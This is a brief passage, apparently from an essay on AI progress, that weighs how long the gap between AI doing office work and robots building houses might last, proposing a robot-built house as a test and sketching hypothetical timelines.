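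They disagree partly about how long the gaps last, which people can measure. Ren and Khoja's robot-built house would be a good test, since a team of robots would have to lay the foundation, put up the frame and install the pipes and wiring without human help. If AI can do nearly all office work by 2028 and robots build the house by 2033, the gap will have lasted about five years, and calling it a stage will seem reasonable. If people are still doing most of the building in 2050, LeCun's distinction will look much more permanent.
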